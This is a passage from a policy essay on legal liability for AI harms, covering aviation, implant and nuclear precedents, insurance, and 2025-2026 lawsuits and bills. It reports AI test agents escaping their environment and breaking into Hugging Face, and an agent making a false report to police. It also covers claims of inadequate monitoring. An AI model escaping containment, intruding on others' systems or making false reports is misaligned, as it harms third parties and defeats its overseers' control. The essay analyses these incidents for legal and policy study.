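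Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the age limit as a natural experiment. They followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003 and estimated how accidents changed when planes lost their coverage. A manufacturer can do little to redesign a plane when it turns 18, so a sudden change at that age should come from the owners and pilots. Once they could no longer sue, pilots flew less often, especially at night, wore seat belts more and filed more flight plans. The chance of an accident fell by about 13.6 percent in the published version, largely because people changed how much and what kind of flying they did, according to Tabarrok's 2013 Marginal Revolution blog post, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*.

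This is good evidence that liability can make users less careful, but it doesn't show whether the threat of lawsuits had made manufacturers design better planes, because the study deliberately held their designs constant. Most advocates of AI liability, however, want to change how developers design their systems.

Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, found another way liability could have increased accidents. They calculated that aircraft manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775 percent between 1976 and 1986, which reduced sales of new planes by 90 percent. By their estimate, the fleet aged as pilots kept flying old planes, and this raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent between 1981 and 2000. The estimate depends on attributing the fall in sales to liability, although a recession and high interest rates also hurt the industry in the early 1980s. If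 they are right, strict liability could also make AI less safe, by delaying a safer model while people go on using an older one.

**Medical implants.** AI companies often warn that liability will stifle innovation, and medical implants are the clearest case of this. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed. Patients with the implants sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and had far more money. Around the same time, other patients sued the companies that supplied silicone for breast implants. Suppliers then began to withdraw from the whole implant market, including from devices the lawsuits didn't involve, such as heart valves.

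*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo 2019) compared patents for implants and other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. It excluded jaw and breast implants, whose failures could have reduced demand. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36 percent relative to other devices. It also fell relative to patenting by foreign implant makers, who could more easily buy materials from foreign suppliers. Congress exempted material suppliers from most liability in 1998, and implant patenting began to recover four or five years later.

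Galasso and Luo estimated the cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, but did not estimate how many injuries the lawsuits prevented. They also note that earlier studies, including one of their own, found that liability increased research or patenting on average, partly because it rewards safer designs. Implants were unusual because DuPont earned little from them. It could leave the market to avoid the risk and still keep nearly all of its revenue, so its own patenting in polymers did not fall.

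Galasso and Luo's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2026) found that when patients sued over a type of medical device, the defendant and its competitors introduced fewer new products of that type. The lawsuits did not affect the introduction of other types of device, and the companies did not patent less.

Galasso and Luo suggest that AI could repeat the experience of implants, because large suppliers sell to many small companies that would go bankrupt if they caused serious harm. A developer might stop selling its model to medical start-ups, for example, if victims could sue it for any harm the start-ups caused. But DuPont did not design the jaw implants, whereas a frontier developer shapes how its model behaves. Chipmakers and cloud computing companies are closer parallels to DuPont, so the case for protecting them from liability is stronger than the case for protecting developers.

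### Nuclear power and the liability cap

Nuclear power is the closest precedent for catastrophic AI risk, because a severe reactor accident could harm many strangers and cost more than the operator could pay. In the 1950s, American utilities were largely unwilling to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance, which insurers did not offer. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957.

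The Act required operators to buy insurance that paid claims regardless of which company had contributed to the accident. Insurers formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, so that no single insurer carried the whole risk. The government covered losses above the insured amount up to a limit, beyond which nobody was liable. In 1975, Congress added a second layer of cover, to which every operator must contribute after a major accident at any plant.

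Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a similar system for AI. It would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences," events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Developers would be strictly liable up to a cap and would have to buy insurance. Liability would be exclusive to the developer, so victims could not sue other companies, such as its suppliers. The law article *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* also recommends strict liability with insurance on the Price-Anderson model.

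Trout defends the cap by pointing out that bankruptcy already limits what a developer pays. If the law sets the cap well above that amount and requires insurance, the developer has a stronger incentive to be careful than it does now. Without a cap, premiums would be prohibitive. Exclusive liability also makes insurance cheaper, because insurers don't have to cover several companies for the same accident. Trout doubts that raising the cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks it would mainly make them do less.

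Weil objects that a cap relieves developers of the risk that matters most. He argues that regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe, so they can control the danger that capped liability doesn't cover, but that they cannot do the same for highly capable AI. He concludes that AI developers should bear as much of the risk of catastrophe as possible, directly or through insurers. In his view, Price-Anderson makes sense only as a way to compensate victims.

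How much a cap would weaken the incentive depends on its level. A $200 billion cap would not affect a company that can pay only $10 billion, and it would still allow the $20 billion punitive award in one version of Weil's clinical-trial example. It would reduce the incentives of the few technology companies that could pay more than that cap. Trout and Weil also differ over what liability is for. Trout argues that a higher cap would mainly reduce activity. But Weil wants developers not to build a system that carries a real chance of a trillion-dollar disaster, so Trout's argument gives Weil a reason to prefer the higher cap.

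The insurance requirement is a bigger problem for Trout's proposal. In his 2025 article, he puts the limit of commercial insurance at about $20 billion, a tenth of the cap he uses as an example. He also expects the market to fail if the law requires much more than $500 million of cover for catastrophic AI risks, unless the government intervenes.

### When insurers reduce risk

Insurance has two opposite effects on safety. A company with insurance has less to lose from an accident (moral hazard), but the insurer can inspect it, charge it more for taking risks or refuse to cover it. Trout finds that insurers' efforts have the greatest potential to outweigh moral hazard for rare catastrophes that harm strangers, because companies have the weakest incentives to prevent them. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though he says it did not fund the research. He describes his review of the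 empirical studies as cursory.

The nuclear pool is his best example. It employs engineers who inspect plants, and it adjusts each plant's premium according to what they find. A 1981 analysis calculated from the premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. The latest government-commissioned estimate was once in 20,000 years. For a fleet of 100 reactors, the insurers' figure implies an accident every four years, and the government-commissioned figure implies one every 200 years. A 1992 study of the accident record found the insurers' figure more accurate.

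But the pool already insured the operator of Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania plant where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. Trout accepts that this supports the skeptics, although nobody knows how many more accidents there would have been without the pool. After the accident, operators set up an institute to inspect each other's plants and a mutual insurer, which its customers own. They had not done so after the 1975 amendment, which made operators share the cost of accidents at other plants. This is a reason to doubt that Friedman's plan to make AI developers share the cost of a catastrophe would prompt similar efforts, though the four years between the amendment and the accident were a short test.

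Insurance against small, frequent pollution has sometimes made companies less careful, while insurance against larger dangers such as leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced harm, as Trout expects. Insurers can also save money by helping customers avoid liability without making anyone safer. Some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who keep damaging information about security failures hidden. Trout thinks insurers are less tempted to do this under strict liability, where hiding evidence of carelessness is less useful. Under a negligence rule, a single insurer covering a whole industry might want safety standards to stay low, because courts often judge a company by what its competitors do.

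Trout therefore recommends requiring only the leading AI developers to carry insurance, for named catastrophic risks and in amounts of perhaps $2 billion or more. They could not insure themselves through their own subsidiaries, as large companies often do. He hopes that they would form a mutual insurer, and if they refused, the government would make insurers create a pool. The insurer would have a strong reason to study the risks before an accident instead of waiting for claims. But insurers have done badly with dangers they had not considered. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, they typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge.

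### From frequent accidents to rare catastrophes

Fishback could detect a 20 percent change in coal-mine deaths because miners died every year in every major coal state. No such study is possible for AI catastrophes. Suppose liability reduced the annual chance of a catastrophe from 1.2 percent to 1 percent, roughly the proportional reduction that Viscusi and Moore found for workplace deaths. The chance of fifty years without a catastrophe would rise from 55 percent to 61 percent, so fifty such years would be almost no evidence of whether liability had reduced the risk.

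Frequent accidents also helped liability work. Insurers could raise an employer's premiums after a year with many injuries, and factory owners could see which machines injured people. AI fraud and chatbot injuries may produce enough claims for insurers to adjust premiums in the same way, so the history of workplaces and products is a reasonable guide to those harms. For catastrophes, insurers and developers would have to rely on models of accidents that have not happened.

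Nuclear insurers do rely on such models, but the government also licensed and inspected the plants, so their safety record cannot show what liability achieved by itself. None of these studies tested anything like Weil's punitive damages. Three Mile Island was a warning shot in his sense, and the industry became safer afterward. Trout attributes the improvement to operators' fear that another accident would destroy public trust in all of them, and to regulators who could take away their licenses.

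## Evidence from 2025 and 2026: lawsuits, incidents, bills and the case for regulation

Families began suing AI companies over their children's suicides in 2024. By late 2026, states were suing over AI agents that had broken into other organizations' computers. Judges have ruled mainly on preliminary questions, so the cases show which claims courts will hear but not yet whether developers will have to pay.

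### What courts have decided

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) was the first major ruling on whether a chatbot is a product. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to fictional characters. She sued in a federal court in Florida, and the company asked the judge to dismiss the case, partly on First Amendment grounds. The judge let most claims go ahead and treated the app as a product for complaints about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for complaints about the ideas the chatbot expressed. The judge also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants, who included Google, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

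The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but the judge's distinction would help victims of AI agents. Someone who loses money to an agent's phishing emails is complaining about what the agent did, not about its ideas. In the European Union, the question is settled by statute, because a new Product Liability Directive covers software from 9 December 2026.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued OpenAI in August 2025, and other families followed. California's courts have grouped many of these suits into one proceeding in San Francisco, called the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, but the name doesn't mean that a court has accepted that ChatGPT is a product. The cases qualified for grouping because they share questions of law and fact, according to *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that represents some of the plaintiffs. In August 2026, the judge approved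 a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). As of December 1, when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026), the families were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

Two rulings from April 2026 also left the question of fault open. A federal judge refused to dismiss a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions. But the judge rejected only an argument for dismissal based on the family's earlier suit in state court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. In the other case, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's ChatGPT account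 blocked and to give his chat logs to the woman suing the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. An order like this can prevent an injury directly, but the woman could ask for it only because she knew who was threatening her.

OpenAI has also asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company argues it could not have known about the shooter's plans and had no duty to warn anyone. Weil worries about a different defense, that nobody could have predicted or prevented the model's own behavior. But if courts accept OpenAI's argument, developers will have less reason to guard against misuse.

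### What the states allege

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its ten counts include negligence, product liability and public nuisance, and it also seeks to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. Eight more states sued on October 14. They mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Iowa added a count over how the company tests autonomous agents.

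These suits don't depend on an injured person coming forward with the money and evidence to sue. But a deceptive advertising claim penalizes a company for what it said about its product, so it can avoid the next claim by promising less.

California's suit, filed in San Francisco on November 16, is closer to the concerns of people who study catastrophic risk. The state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and making deceptive claims about safety. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), it alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate monitoring or safeguards, and that a July break-in by its agents was "entirely foreseeable." No court has yet tested these allegations.

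A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as the use of a road or a river. Courts disagree about how far this extends. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld an order making lead paint companies pay to clean up homes, but Oklahoma's highest court rejected a nuisance claim over opioids in 2021. California has therefore picked a theory that its courts have accepted before, though nobody has used it successfully against an AI developer.

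Four nonprofits have asked a California court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents at several developers, including an agent's false report to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs don't ask for damages, so a victory would work more like regulation by a judge than like a tort award.

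### The Hugging Face break-in as a test case

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. The known data loss was fairly harmless. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, describes the lost data as the answers to a test of hacking skill. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for the cost of investigating the break-in and securing its systems, whether it recovered anything would depend heavily on the liability rule.

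Under negligence, Hugging Face could probably show carelessness if California's allegations are true. It could easily name two missing precautions, better monitoring and a more secure place to run the tests. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues imagined a similar case, in which a computer worm escapes while a company is assessing a model and damages millions of machines. They thought the company could plausibly be liable under existing law. But their worm damaged property, while Hugging Face's costs may count as purely economic loss, which negligence law usually doesn't cover. Weil emphasizes the difficulty of identifying a precaution the developer should have taken, but in this case the limit Ramakrishnan found on the duty of care may matter more.

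Porcaro, who teaches at Duke Law School, would apply strict liability for ultrahazardous activities to advanced AI. He argues that it poses a risk to digital infrastructure that no precaution can fully remove. Under his rule, the company hosting a model and the person using it might each be liable for all of the harm, and a jury wouldn't have to interpret the latest safety research. He concedes that the doctrine has centered on physical injuries and property damage, so a court would have to extend it to cover data theft. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if the courts see AI as socially useful.

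The break-in is also weaker evidence for Porcaro's rule than it seems. The doctrine is for risks that remain despite reasonable care. If California is right that OpenAI ran dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, OpenAI did not take reasonable care, and the incident provides little evidence of how much risk would have remained if it had.

Two Rhode Island bills, S 358 and H 8052, would have courts ask whether an AI system's act would be a tort if a human had done it. Weil, who helped design S 358, explains that the victim would also have to show that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended the act or could reasonably have foreseen it. The developer would then be liable without proof of fault. Some torts depend on intent, so S 358 would let a court presume that an AI system had the state of mind the court would infer from the same conduct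 by a person. This presumption would help Hugging Face, because a person who deliberately breaks into a company's computers can commit a tort, although courts often require some damage to the computers or loss of their use.

S 358 assumes that the developer and the user are different parties, but OpenAI was running its own agents. If OpenAI counts as the user and should have foreseen the break-in, Hugging Face might fail the bill's test and still have to prove negligence. A legislature could fix this by stating that a developer is liable for its internal use.

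The Future of Life Institute's model bill, published in July 2026, would not give Hugging Face a strict liability claim. The bill imposes strict liability only for catastrophes, with a threshold of roughly 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

Weil's punitive damages are meant for warning shots like this one. Suppose Hugging Face was the only victim and lost $2 million. If a jury found that the test had carried a one-in-100,000 chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe, Hugging Face would receive $10 million in punitive damages on top of compensation for its losses. If the jury put the chance at one in 1,000, the punitive damages would be $1 billion. The public facts about the break-in don't establish which estimate is closer. Hugging Face could collect punitive damages only if it had a valid claim for its own $2 million, so it might receive nothing in a state that adopted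 Weil's damages without changing the rule on economic loss.

### The case for putting regulation first

Van der Merwe and colleagues call tort law's role "subsidiary" and would choose regulation if they could have only one. Besides damages too large for any company to pay, they point out that a victim of AI-enabled theft may never learn that AI was involved. Some harms, such as election interference, cause no injury that anyone can sue over. Lawsuits can also take years or even decades to reach a judgment, and those that settle create no new rules. Van der Merwe and colleagues would still keep tort law alongside regulation, because it can adapt to new dangers case by case, many courts in many states are harder for an industry to influence than one agency, and a company that breaks a safety rule gives plaintiffs strong evidence of negligence.

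Ramakrishnan has since added a more troubling objection, that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own models. If a company studies whether its agents can escape from a test and they later do, plaintiffs can use its records to show that it knew of the danger. Society depends on developers to discover these risks because few others have the access to do so. Ramakrishnan therefore considers liability alone "in certain respects perverse." He wants government institutions or neutral outside experts to have the power to check that developers are investigating risks properly.

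Events since the break-in support him to some extent. The states that sued in October cite OpenAI's own admissions about Hugging Face, so the company's openness has given its opponents evidence. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and withheld the full list of incidents it knew about. Companies have other reasons for secrecy, such as protecting their reputations and trade secrets. A regulator that could fine developers would also tempt them to hide problems, so Ramakrishnan's proposal depends on outsiders being able to check for themselves.

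The punitive damages Weil proposes could give developers more reason for secrecy. An internal estimate that a model had a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe would be the most useful document a plaintiff could find. Weil would also count risks the developer should have known about, so a developer would gain less by not investigating them, but the plaintiff would then have to prove what the missing research would have found.

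Weil replies to advocates of regulation that regulators would have to estimate the same risks as juries, but earlier and with less information. They also know less about the technology than the companies do. Some of their rules would be too strict and others too lax, and a company that complied would have little reason to look for better precautions. He adds that people who disagree about the size of AI risks can't easily agree on rules, whereas liability grows with the harm that actually occurs.

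These arguments are strong against a rule that requires an official to decide how capable a model may become, but weaker against one that requires developers to monitor their agents during dangerous tests. The monitoring rule requires only a rough judgment that escapes are possible and monitoring is cheap. Weil thinks companies would take such obvious precautions without a rule if they expected to be liable. Negligence law already applied to OpenAI, and if California is right, OpenAI did not take them. Weil could fairly answer that existing law gave OpenAI little reason to expect to pay large damages.

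Weil answers the complaint that courts move slowly by saying that legislation can set liability in advance, and that he is not arguing for judge-made law. This meets the objection but gives up a practical advantage, because his plan, like regulation, then needs a legislature to act.

He concedes that developers could move to countries with weaker liability rules, and he doubts that a treaty under which the United States and China enforced each other's judgments is feasible. He also grants that liability would work badly if governments nationalized AI development. Companies may be unable to protect their models from hackers working for foreign governments, however large the damages they would owe, so he accepts that some security rules and direct government help may be necessary.

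Racing between developers is another limit on what tort liability can do. In Weil's example, Meta publishes a model, and Chinese developers learn enough from it to move closer to the frontier. OpenAI then rushes out a system that hurts someone. The victim might sue OpenAI, but no court would make Meta pay for increasing the pressure. Weil thinks this may justify directly regulating the publication of models.

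### Industry's case and its allies

Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, argued in 2025 that liability rules would stifle innovation, hurt small developers most and leave companies with dozens of different state laws to follow. He thought judges and state governments lacked the expertise to apply liability rules consistently while norms for AI were still forming. He supported a ten-year federal moratorium on many state AI regulations. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill.

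Weil agrees that governments lack expertise, but sees this as a reason to prefer liability, because it leaves the choice of precautions to companies. He argues that useful AI would still attract investment even if developers had to pay for the harm it causes. The medical implant lawsuits are a reason to be cautious about liability, but mainly about suing the developers' suppliers.

Weil responds to the concern about differing state laws by arguing that the basic principles of negligence are much the same everywhere and that strict liability gives companies no compliance rules to follow. This is only partly convincing. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to differ considerably over whether a developer is liable for misuse by others, as they already do over whether gun makers are liable for mass shootings. States could also define the covered systems differently. Weil sees an argument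 for a federal liability law, which would address Frazier's concern without removing liability.

OpenAI has supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would shield developers, including some careless ones, from liability for catastrophes if they publish safety reports. The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The Future of Life Institute's bill has nearly the same threshold, but would make developers liable above it even if they had been careful.

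The shield would matter most for disasters that a developer could afford to pay for. For the hypothetical company that can pay $10 billion, a safety measure that cuts the chance of a $10 billion accident from 2 percent to 1 percent saves $100 million on average under strict liability. The same measure would save it nothing in damages under the shield once it had published its reports. A developer can publish a report without taking good precautions. Supporters could borrow Ramakrishnan's argument and say that companies protected from lawsuits would be more open about risks, but Ramakrishnan also wants outsiders to check the work.

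### Congress after the break-in

In September 2025, a year before the Hugging Face incident led to hearings, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act. The bill would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers who fail to take reasonable care. It would override state law only where the two conflict, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, objected that Hawley's proposals would set back American AI and the economy.

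In September 2026, senators were discussing a draft bill that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the draft would also let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. The draft borrows the term "duty of care" from tort law, but it is really ex ante regulation. Depending on its wording, it could prevent states from passing bills like Rhode Island's.

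Hawley held a hearing on the agent attacks on September 30. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that he had just announced a bill to make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Recklessness generally means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, so it is harder to prove than negligence. The bill would improve on existing law for Hugging Face mainly if it covered financial losses. The bill would also apply criminal penalties for hacking to companies and users who deploy agents to commit crimes. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the senators that hacking laws may be hard to use because prosecutors have to prove intent, and he urged Congress to adopt strict liability. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company wanted to work with Congress on legislation that "materially raises the safety bar."

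Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had introduced the bill by October 1, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Later that month, a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November and began preparing bills on independent testing, consumer safeguards and company liability, EconoTimes reported in *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). Any such bill will normally need President Trump's signature, and he has urged restraint on regulation so that American companies can compete with China. The day before Hawley's hearing, the White House announced that AI executives had signed a set of safety commitments, which Trump called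 "morally binding."
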